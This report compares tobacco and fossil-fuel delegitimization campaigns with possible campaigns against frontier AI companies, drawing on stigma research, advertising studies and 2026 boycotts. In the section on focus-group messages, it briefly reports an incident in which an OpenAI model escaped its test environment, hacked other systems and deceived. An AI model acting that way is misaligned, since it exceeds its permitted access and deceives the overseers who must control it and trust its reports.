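# Delegitimizing profitable industries: tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns as models for frontier AI

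## What it means for an industry to lose legitimacy

An organization or industry has legitimacy when people generally believe it acts properly by the standards of their society. Delegitimization is the deliberate attempt to take that legitimacy away from an industry. Health campaigners have tried to delegitimize tobacco companies for decades, and climate campaigners have tried to do the same to producers of coal, oil and gas since about 2012. Both groups wanted governments, investors and the public to stop treating these companies as normal businesses. Some opponents of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would like to delegitimize the companies that build it.

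### Legitimacy and its absence

The usual definition comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman, who in 1995 called legitimacy "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms and beliefs. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, drops the word "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. A person who dislikes a bank, for example, can still think it has a right to trade.

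The same review sorts organizations into four states. An old food company is *accepted* when shoppers buy from it without a second thought, and *proper* when inspectors have just checked its factory and passed it. It becomes *debated* after an outbreak of listeria, and would be *illegitimate* if society concluded that it should change radically or cease to exist. Being accepted is safer for a company than passing an inspection, because nobody is questioning its legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues expect the middle states to be unstable, with most cases moving to one end or the other. Tobacco fits that expectation badly, since cigarette makers are still legal, profitable and under attack more than sixty years after the US government's first report on smoking and health.

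The review also takes from earlier work a distinction between performance challenges, which accuse an organization of doing its job badly, and value challenges, which deny that anyone should be doing the job. A complaint that a chatbot invents facts is a performance challenge, while a demand that nobody build a certain kind of AI is a value challenge, which better engineering does not answer.

A company that loses legitimacy mostly loses other people's willingness to deal with it. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of gamblers who happily buy a state lottery ticket but would never bet with an illegal bookmaker, even at much better odds.

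### Why unpopularity and regulation are different

American opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, shows how unpopular an industry can become without losing its partners. In August 2025 Americans were evenly split on a hypothetical data centre in their community, with 43% for and 42% against. A year later 15% were for and 75% against, according to polling for the climate news platform *Heatmap* cited in Ellmen's *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (2026). More than 500 US municipalities had blocked or curbed construction. Yet in November 2026 investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a record initial public offering, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The local bans are a real obstacle to building, but people who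 oppose a data centre nearby have not necessarily stopped using AI.

Ordinary regulation often makes an industry more legitimate. When a food factory passes inspection, shoppers have more reason to trust the company. A government safety test for AI models could do the same for a developer whose model passed, which is a problem for campaigners who want both to require tests and to stigmatize the industry.

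Garfield Mahood, then head of Canada's Non-Smokers' Rights Association, argued in *Telling the Truth About the Tobacco Industry* (2002) that the normal regulatory mindset suits an industry whose product has a safe level of use. Because cigarettes kill people who use them exactly as the manufacturer intends, he argued, government should stop trying to hold the industry to the standards of legitimate business and should undermine its marketing as far as the law permits. He wanted to end the industry as it then existed "by starving the industry of customers", not by prohibition. Private firms can also help without being required to. The US pharmacy chain CVS voluntarily stopped selling tobacco, which *Understanding Community Norms Surrounding Tobacco Sales* treats as a possible early sign that selling cigarettes was ceasing to be normal.

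### Stigma, denormalization and taboo

Stigma is a mark of disgrace that leads others to shun whoever carries it. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whose 1963 book started the modern research, wrote of an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and reduces a whole person to "a tainted, discounted one". In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, Link and Phelan (2001) describe how people pick out a difference and label it, connect the label to a stereotype, and set "them" apart from "us". Those who carry the label then lose status and suffer discrimination. In their account, stigma depends on the people doing the labelling having enough social, economic or political power for their rejection to have consequences.

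In a 1987 experiment, Link and colleagues gave people a description of someone identified as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Respondents who believed that mental patients are dangerous rejected the person only when the description carried the mental-patient label. Something similar may hold for companies. A voter can believe for years that advanced AI is dangerous and think no worse of a particular developer until someone connects that developer to the danger.

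The theory is about people, though, and only the part about shunning applies to corporations. A corporation has no feelings to hurt, and it can change its name, as Philip Morris did when it became Altria in 2003.

Industry denormalization is campaigning that presents companies, rather than their customers, as deviant. California's health department pioneered it with advertisements saying that the tobacco industry "is not your friend". Mahood, who wanted Canada to follow, compared cigarette companies to the mosquitoes in a malaria epidemic and argued that health authorities would be foolish to talk only to the patients. California's campaign was run by a state agency with an advertising budget, so it began with the power that Link and Phelan consider necessary for stigma. Critics of AI companies have so far had much less power.

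A taboo is stronger than a stigma. It is a prohibition so widely accepted that hardly anyone considers breaking it, whatever the gain. For example, no government short of revenue estimates how much it could raise from a slave market. Cigarettes are stigmatized in many countries, but they are far from taboo, since shops sell them and governments tax them.

### Four things a campaign can attack

Campaigners have to decide where the disgrace should land, and they have four main choices.

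| Target | Tobacco | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The smoker | A student or office worker who relies on a chatbot |
| The product | The cigarette | The AI model |
| The company | Philip Morris | OpenAI or Anthropic |
| An activity | Marketing to children | Training superintelligence |

Campaigns against a product can stigmatize its users even when nobody intends it. Sæbø and Lund (2024), in *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, analysed surveys of 7,792 Norwegians from 2011 and 2013, and 59.1% agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes. They think this is probably an unintended consequence of policies meant to make smoking abnormal. The stigma falls unevenly, because Norwegian smokers more often have low incomes and little education, while people of high social standing were more likely to perceive it. Mahood criticized the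 Canadian health ministry for preferring smokers as a softer target. Campaigners had got industry denormalization into the national strategy of 1999, but officials then redirected it towards smoking and cigarettes, which spared the companies.

Plain packaging is the clearest attack on the product, because it removes the pack's appeal without targeting the smoker. *The association between new graphic health warning labels on tobacco products*, a study of South Korean adolescents, presents denormalizing the industry as the logical next step, one that would justify controls on supply. An AI model is harder to disgrace than a cigarette because the same model has uses that most people welcome, such as drafting a letter or checking a diagnosis, and uses that they fear, such as writing malicious code.

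Attacking a single activity avoids some of that trouble. *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"* credits part of tobacco control's success to campaigns against particular practices, such as advertising to children and lying to government officials, and recommends the same approach for food companies. For AI, the equivalent target would be training superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People could keep using today's chatbots, and a developer could renounce training superintelligence and keep the rest of its business.

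This target's weakness is that outsiders cannot easily see it. Anyone can recognize a cigarette advertisement outside a school, but a training run happens inside a data centre, and a company can always claim that its next model will fall short of superintelligence. Stigmatizing the activity therefore requires an agreed threshold that observers can check.

### How a norm spreads

Political scientists who study norms among states divide their spread into three stages. In the first, *emergence*, a few committed people try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. If a critical mass of governments is persuaded, a *cascade* begins, in which others follow to conform and look respectable, often without much pressure at home. In the last stage, *internalization*, the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop arguing about it. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries to give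 women the vote, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Many norms never win over enough governments to start a cascade.

A prohibition becomes a taboo once people internalize it. Smoking indoors is close to taboo in Norway, where Sæbø and Lund call smoke-free indoor space the standard norm. The idea that oil companies are unfit partners for a government has not spread widely, since most governments with oil in their territory still license its extraction. A norm against training superintelligence is still emerging.

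Progress can also reverse. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* (East, Hitchman and colleagues, 2019) followed daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83% in 2002 to 87% in 2006–2007, then fell to 78% by 2013–2015, even as governments tightened their tobacco laws. East and colleagues had predicted the opposite and could not establish why it happened. Their figures measure disapproval of smoking, not of cigarette companies, but they count against assuming that stigma persists on its own.

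### The two campaigns in dates

Moral crusades against tobacco are much older than the modern campaign. After 1950, according to Tobacco in History and Culture's *Antismoking Movement From 1950* (2016), campaigners gained scientific evidence of disease to support their case.

| Year | Industry | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Tobacco | The US Surgeon General publishes his first report on smoking and health |
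| 1971 | Tobacco | A US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising takes effect |
| 1989 | Tobacco | California starts its tobacco control programme |
| 1994 | Tobacco | US states begin to sue cigarette companies |
| 1998 | Tobacco | 46 states settle with the companies for $206 billion |
| 2003 | Tobacco | Governments adopt a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco control |
| 2012 | Fossil fuels | The climate group 350.org takes a campaign for divestment, the sale of fossil fuel shares, to US universities |
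| 2015 | Fossil fuels | Journalists publish Exxon's early internal research on climate change; governments adopt the Paris Agreement |
| 2017 | Fossil fuels | Cities and counties in California sue oil companies over climate damage |
| 2023 | Fossil fuels | Governments at the UN climate summit in Dubai call for a transition away from fossil fuels |
| 2026 | Tobacco | Two public health researchers publish a plan to dismantle the industry in stages |

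The plan in the last row is Maddox and Bradbrook's *Abolition by design* (2026), which relies on regulatory, fiscal and enforcement powers that states already have. Thirty-four years passed between the Surgeon General's report and the states' settlement, and the steps in between did not all advance the campaign against tobacco. US broadcasters had been carrying antismoking messages to balance cigarette commercials. When the ban ended the commercials, the number of antismoking messages fell too, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Role of the Media* (2020).

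### The frontier AI companies in late 2026

Ellmen names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI as the large American frontier developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI as the major Chinese ones. Their businesses are very different. Google and Meta were huge online advertising companies long before chatbots, and xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX.

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and SpaceX about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The oil company Saudi Aramco raised $25.6 billion when it went public in 2019, less than a third of what Anthropic raised. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still private, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put its worth at $1.25 trillion. Its revenue for the three months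 to September was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

OpenAI's revenue had reached $10bn a quarter, but its losses were growing and it "remains far off from profitability", according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So people who call frontier AI profitable are often describing what investors expect of it.

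### The argument to be tested

The argument against treating AI companies as the next tobacco companies is that frontier AI should be harder to stigmatize than cigarettes, or even coal. Stigma works only if enough people and institutions are willing to shun an industry, and some have reasons not to shun AI. Shareholders, suppliers and staff have a strong reason to put up with some disgrace, because AI is profitable or investors are confident that it will be. AI is also widely useful. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) counted more than 9 million paying business users in February, who would have to condemn a tool they work with. Governments prize AI too. OpenAI lists them among its customers, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove guardrails that stop its models from selecting targets autonomously, a request that Ellmen reports the company resisted. By comparison,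 few people would defend cigarettes as useful, and governments prized coal but could replace it with other fuels.

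## Shaming the companies: the accusations and their measured effects

Campaigners who want people to shun an industry usually claim that its companies do serious harm, and that the people running them know this, profit from it, and carry on when they could stop. The accusation is weaker if any part is missing. If a medicine has a side effect that nobody could have foreseen, for example, the drug company has done harm, but most people would call it an accident. Campaigners made the full accusation against arms makers in the 1930s and oil companies in 2012, and some now make it against AI developers.

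### Merchants of death

In 1934 H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen published *Merchants of Death*, a history of the arms trade that became a bestseller in the United States. They described manufacturers who armed both sides of a conflict and bribed officials to win orders. Many Americans already regretted entering the First World War, and the book gave them someone to blame. That year the Senate set up a committee of inquiry under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. It held 93 hearings over eighteen months and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, whose company had made explosives for the Allies.

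The Nye Committee documented large wartime profits and bribery abroad, but it never proved that arms makers or bankers had pushed the United States into World War I. The accusation still had consequences. From 1935, Congress passed Neutrality Acts banning arms sales to countries at war and made arms manufacturers register with the government. DuPont began advertising "better things for better living" through chemistry. The inquiry ended in 1936, when Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of misleading Congress and angry senators cut off his funds.

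Rearmament then ended most of the stigma. After war broke out in Europe in 1939, Congress let the warring countries buy American weapons for cash. In December 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the country to become "the great arsenal of democracy", and companies that Nye had questioned a few years earlier were now contractors in a national cause. But making money from weapons still carried some stigma. When DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium plant for the atomic bomb, it took a fee of one dollar because its managers did not want to be called profiteers again.

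Engelbrecht and Hanighen had partly expected this. They argued that the arms trade grew out of nationalism and militarism, and that governments wanted what it sold. If a government came to see frontier AI as necessary in a conflict, it could restore its developers' reputations just as quickly.

### A rogue industry

In July 2012 the writer Bill McKibben, a co-founder of 350.org, published "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math" in *Rolling Stone*. His accusation rested on three numbers. Governments had agreed to try to keep global warming below 2°C. To have about an 80% chance of staying under that limit, humanity could emit roughly 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by mid-century. Burning the coal, oil and gas that companies and state producers already counted as reserves would release 2,795 billion tonnes.

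2,795 ÷ 565 ≈ 4.9

The industry therefore held almost five times as much carbon as the world could safely burn, so about 80% of it would have to stay underground. McKibben put the value of the reserves at about $27 trillion, so staying within the limit would mean writing off some $20 trillion. He called fossil fuels "a rogue industry, reckless like no other force on Earth".

By this arithmetic, an oil company would cause the harm by carrying out its business plan. It could answer a complaint about a spill by building safer tankers, but this objection was to selling the reserves it had told shareholders it owned. McKibben also had a tactical reason for targeting companies. He thought that a movement needs an enemy, and that asking people to feel guilty about their own cars had achieved little.

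The companies could reply that their customers burn the fuel and want to keep burning it. McKibben's total also included reserves owned by governments such as Kuwait's, and American campaigners had little hope of shaming those governments.

### Reckless AI developers

The accusation against AI developers has a different weak point, since critics can easily show that the companies know of the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, whereas tobacco and oil companies had disputed the evidence against them.

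The harm from frontier AI is much harder to show, because the worst of it is a prediction. Critics of cigarettes could count deaths, and McKibben could divide one published figure by another. Critics of frontier AI cannot do a similar calculation, because nobody has established how capable a model can become before it is catastrophically dangerous. People who reject the prediction have little reason to call the developers reckless.

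The developers also deny that they have a real choice, because less careful competitors would carry on if they stopped. Oil companies can say much the same about their rivals. AI developers add that a careful company that leads the field can make the technology safer for everyone, which no oil company could plausibly say about extracting oil first.

### How anti-industry advertising works

The longest test of shaming companies comes from tobacco. In 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, and in April 1990 the state began spending some of the money on television advertisements. In one, an actor playing a tobacco executive tells colleagues in a smoky boardroom that the company needs new customers because the old ones keep quitting or dying. "We're not in this business for our health," he says. The advertisement portrays him as knowing about the harm, profiting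 from it and intending to continue.

Ordinary antismoking advertisements focus on the danger of cigarettes, which can be part of their appeal to teenagers. Industry denormalization gives teenagers a different reason to refuse, which is that tobacco executives are trying to manipulate them. Hammond, Fong and colleagues (2006) explain in *Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries* that campaigns often use companies' own words and images to show this manipulation, because young people resent it.

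In 1998, Florida built a youth campaign called "truth" on the idea. The American Legacy Foundation, a charity set up with money from the 1998 tobacco settlement, took it nationwide in 2000. *If you smoke, you stink* (Voigt, 2013) describes two of the advertisements. In one, campaigners surround a tobacco company's headquarters with body bags, and in the other, they approach a marketing director with a lie detector.

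The settlement barred the foundation from vilifying tobacco companies. Lorillard, which made Newport cigarettes, threatened to enforce that clause and fought the foundation in court until 2006, when Delaware's supreme court ruled that the advertisements did not violate the clause.

### What the campaigns did to smoking

The economist Matthew Farrelly and colleagues produced the best-known estimates of the truth campaign's effects. In a 2005 study, they used national surveys of students aged roughly 13 to 18, which showed that the share who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Smoking fell faster in areas with more exposure to the campaign's advertisements. From that difference, they estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline, or 1.6 percentage points, equivalent to some 300,000 fewer young smokers. In 2009 they estimated that it had kept about 450,000 adolescents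 from starting to smoke by 2004.

Exposure to the campaign was not randomized across areas, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Cigarette prices also rose sharply after the settlement, but a nationwide price rise would not by itself make smoking fall faster where more people saw the advertisements.

Farrelly and colleagues earlier compared the truth campaign with "Think. Don't Smoke", Philip Morris's own youth campaign. Teenagers who had seen truth held stronger views against tobacco, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more open to smoking.

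In 2012 Ruth Malone, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero reviewed 60 studies of industry denormalization, covering nine outcomes related to smoking. Most of the studies suggested that denormalization reduces smoking, keeps some people from starting and makes more smokers intend to quit. Results for some other outcomes were mixed, which the reviewers attributed partly to study design. They found that more exposure was associated with larger effects.

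Hammond and colleagues examined whether smokers who think badly of the industry are more likely to quit. They interviewed 9,058 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in late 2002, and reached about three quarters of them again about eight months later. More than three quarters of the smokers said that tobacco companies could not be trusted to tell the truth. The third with the strongest anti-industry beliefs had nearly twice the odds of intending to quit as the third with the weakest. The difference was larger for the belief that society disapproves of smoking, which was associated with 2.6 times the odds.

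By the second interview, 9% of the smokers had quit. Anti-industry beliefs at the first interview did not predict who would quit, but smokers who had become more hostile to the industry between interviews were somewhat more likely to have done so, with 1.35 times the odds. The advertisements may have helped them quit, or they may have quit first and come to resent the companies afterwards.

Smokers who distrusted tobacco companies did not always blame them, either. In Canada, 76% of smokers disagreed that tobacco companies could be trusted to tell the truth, but only 51% agreed that the companies should take responsibility for the harm smoking causes. A poll on distrust of AI companies may likewise overstate how many people hold them responsible for harm.

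These studies measured smoking, and Malone and her colleagues explicitly did not examine whether denormalization erodes the industry's power. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* comes closer to that question. According to the paper, the World Health Organization's treaty, advertising bans and plain packaging denormalized tobacco companies and reduced their part in public health debates, especially in rich countries. But these are laws, and their effect is hard to separate from that of shame.

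The truth campaign succeeded by keeping teenagers from starting to smoke, but most people who want to stop the training of superintelligence would gain little if teenagers stopped using chatbots for homework. They need governments to act or developers to change course, and the tobacco research offers little evidence about either.

### Whether the shame lands on smokers

The main ethical objection to denormalizing smoking is that it harms smokers. Voigt describes a British health service advertisement in which a man walks up to a woman in a bar, smells smoke on her and leaves in disgust. The advertisement gives no health information. In one American study Voigt cites, 38% of smokers agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes. In another, smokers said smoking bans made them feel like lepers. Some smokers hide the habit from their doctors, which makes it harder to get help. Some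 employers, including the World Health Organization, refuse to hire smokers.

The burden is unequal outside Norway too. In Scotland, adult smoking fell from 28% in 2003 to 21% in 2016. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* describes smoking there as clustered in the most disadvantaged areas, with the stigma falling mainly on people who were already marginalized.

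The ethicist Ronald Bayer has defended such policies. He grants that they may be unfair in the near term, but argues that if they work, they greatly benefit the people they burden. Sæbø and Lund found that Norwegian smokers who planned to quit perceived more stigma than any other group. This is consistent with Bayer's argument, but it could also be because people who already want to quit are more sensitive to disapproval. Voigt doubts that anyone could weigh shame and lost jobs against better health on a single scale.

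Targeting the companies is supposed to avoid the problem. California's health department wrote in 1998 that its campaign had moved the blame to the industry and cast smokers as its victims. Voigt agrees that this is an advantage and cites research suggesting that such advertisements turn smokers' guilt into anger. She also considers whether a liberal government should attack a legal industry this way, and answers that it already taxes cigarettes, restricts their advertising and requires warnings on packs. But anti-industry advertisements cannot protect smokers from the smoking bans and hiring rules that often accompany them.

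Campaigners against AI also have a practical reason not to target users. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups of Americans who turned a dial up or down as they listened to messages about AI. The claim that AI is making people dumber did poorly because participants who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about children.

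### Whether radical demands shifted the climate debate

Researchers could measure the effect of McKibben's campaign on politics as well as on consumers. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study organizations, analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They were looking for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes other people's milder demands look reasonable.

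They found that the call for universities to sell their fossil fuel shares gained limited ground, while ideas that had been marginal in the American debate, such as a carbon tax, received more attention and became more respectable. Terms such as "stranded assets", meaning reserves that lose their value because nobody is allowed to burn them, also spread into the financial press. On this account, McKibben's accusation helped people who would not have called Exxon a public enemy themselves.

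The evidence is suggestive at best. Those years also included Barack Obama's re-election and the preparations for the Paris Agreement, either of which could have drawn attention to carbon taxes. Despite the attention, Congress has never passed a carbon tax. If the effect is real, though, people who call AI developers evil might make a compulsory safety test look moderate.

### Moral stigma against AI developers

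The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023) made the fullest case for stigmatizing AI in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Miller predicted that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence would turn the public against AI, and that moral disgust would then spread to everyone connected with the industry.

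Miller thought stigma could cut off four things that AI research needs. Talented people would leave first, since they are used to prestige and could earn good money elsewhere in computing. Investors would avoid AI, as many already avoid tobacco and weapons. Suppliers, from chip sellers to accountants, would refuse to work with AI companies. Governments could agree on bans more easily, as they did on chemical weapons after the First World War. He expected stigma to slow AI more than regulation could.

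In 2023 Miller said he was only forecasting. He has since argued that people should deliberately shame those who build, fund and lobby for AGI, and then offer them a way back if they resign and blow the whistle. He says technical warnings are not enough, because listeners will doubt that a danger is real if those who describe it stay friendly with the people causing it.

Other people who fear AI have answered that this would backfire. They say that calling researchers evil ends the conversation, while calling only their work evil leaves them room to change jobs. An OpenAI safety employee told Miller that he doubted the tactic would work, and that comparisons with Nazis in the same discussion made him less willing to talk to the people making them. Miller replied that a decade of friendly persuasion had not worked.

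A more serious problem is that many of the leading experts on AI work for the companies that build it. The public could ask doctors about smoking and climate scientists about global warming, and few of them worked for the industries in question. If campaigners drive AI experts into defending their employers, they lose some of their most credible witnesses. Shame might also have the most effect on the researchers with the most scruples, who would quit and leave the work to colleagues with fewer.

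Nobody has measured the effect of moral stigma on AI researchers, so both sides argue from analogy. Miller's forecast runs to 2043. Investors have so far done the opposite of what he expected, as in Anthropic's record share sale, but he was predicting how they would act after a backlash had grown strong.

### Doom trolling and propaganda

Some critics shame AI companies for spreading fear. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses them of "doom trolling", or publicizing catastrophes that their own products might cause. He compares them to a carmaker that announces its trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich shareholders.

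Newport makes the familiar accusation about knowledge, profit and choice, but he does not think the catastrophe is coming. He wants AI developers to behave like normal consumer product companies and explain what their tools are good for, which would make them more legitimate. Campaigners who borrow his phrase accuse the companies of hypocrisy, but they also imply that the danger is invented.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar charge against the campaigners. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. He points to a British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment did better. He compares AI to nuclear power, arguing that exaggerated fears held nuclear power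 back and that the fuels burned in its place caused millions of early deaths.

Testing a message does not make it false, and companies test theirs too. Ng's complaint is fair when campaigners promote a harm they privately consider minor. Doing so would be a foolish risk, because their case depends on being more honest than the companies.

### The 2026 boycotts

The QuitGPT campaign asked consumers to boycott ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to support Donald Trump. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, reported that the campaign grew rapidly at the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and OpenAI took over a contract worth up to $200 million.

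The reaction was fast. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher than usual, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). One-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775% that Saturday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and by Monday Claude was the most popular phone app in the country. By QuitGPT's own count, quoted by MediaPost, 2.5 million people took some action, including 1.5 million who cancelled paid subscriptions.

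OpenAI kept the contract, but according to DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and planned to revise its wording on surveillance.

Lasting damage is harder to find. QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a youth-led movement worried about OpenAI's power as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (Makwana, 2026) reported that ChatGPT reached 1 billion monthly users that month, although paid subscriptions had dropped.

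Even that drop is hard to attribute to the boycott, because people often cancel AI subscriptions. Researchers led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. The four big providers kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year, according to *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), so more than half left. Only 2.9% of consumers paid for a major AI service in April, so most of the public cannot join a subscription boycott.

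Egan's team found that people increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes. This makes it easy to boycott one company, and the organizers of Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology companies, said the most effective boycotts were "narrow and easy". But it also limits how much a boycott can affect the industry. Many people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, which also trains frontier models, much as a smoker who switches from Marlboro to Camel hurts Philip Morris but not the tobacco industry. The boycott rewarded Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon and probably made it more legitimate.

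### Messages that blame AI companies

Researchers have tested many messages about AI, but mostly to learn which dangers worry people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Extinction came last in every demographic group, which is awkward for campaigners who mainly accuse the companies of risking everyone's lives.

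*UK Compass*, a study of British opinion that surveyed 2,774 adults, comes closer to testing blame. Participants rated five policy messages from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages that named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy scored highest. Hopeful messages that held nobody responsible did well at first, then lost their appeal when people thought them over, and divided people by party.

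The same research found that presenting AI regulation as reining in billionaires' power appealed to both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. This fits an existing public belief, since 68% expect AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. But the best-scoring messages each named a culprit, a harm and a solution, so their scores don't show how much naming the culprit contributed. People were also rating how persuasive a message sounded, which is weak evidence that they would refuse to work for a company or buy its shares.

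The American focus groups suggest that one documented incident may do more than executives' warnings to persuade conservatives that the companies are reckless. In July 2026 Engagious told participants that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had themselves warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The comparison is rough, because focus groups are small and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script.

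## Manufactured doubt, and an industry that announces its own dangers

Manufactured doubt is an industry's organized effort to make settled evidence of harm look uncertain. Tobacco companies did this for decades and oil companies followed them, which let campaigners accuse both industries of lying as well as of doing harm. Some critics now accuse AI companies of the same thing, but the accusation is harder to sustain because the heads of several of these companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

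### How tobacco companies made doubt

By 1953, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and *Reader's Digest* had reported the link. That December, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they feared for their industry's existence. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* explains that the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them it would be better to fund science than to shun it. They could find researchers who doubted the link with cancer and give them a bigger audience.

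On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*. The companies called the link between smoking and cancer a theory, described their customers' health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised a research committee led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

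By 1986 the committee, under a new name, said it had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that lawyers often made the funding decisions and turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking is dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic science of cancer. Some went to studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the research was good, which made it more useful to the companies. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

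The best-known statement of the strategy is a 1969 proposal from Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* makes an educated guess that the author was a marketing manager. He was planning Kool advertisements with added text about smoking and disease, which the company then tested on focus groups. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the industry's lobby group described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

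These papers did so much damage because other documents showed that executives knew smoking was dangerous. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo about the Surgeon General's coming report, and PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as proof that senior people already knew. Leaks and lawsuits made the documents public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. She dated the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting, according to CNNMoney (2006).

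*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that tobacco companies took over many of their methods in the 1950s from sugar companies, which had developed them first.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon had its own climate scientists, and they predicted global warming well. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, much the same as independent researchers. They also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

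In public the company was much less sure. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or sheer speculation. Supran and Oreskes had measured this gap in an earlier study, from 2017. About 80% of the company's internal documents acknowledged that people were warming the planet, while 81% of its paid editorials, mostly in the *New York Times*, expressed doubt.

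ExxonMobil has answered that its critics cherry-pick, and that its scientists published much of their work in journals that anyone could read. The second point is true, and it makes the company look less secretive than the cigarette makers. Its accurate projections show that executives had good information, but not that they believed it, because nobody in 1982 could be certain which forecasts would come true. A 1998 communications plan is better evidence of intent. An Exxon lobbyist helped draft it for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, and it defined victory as the point when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science.

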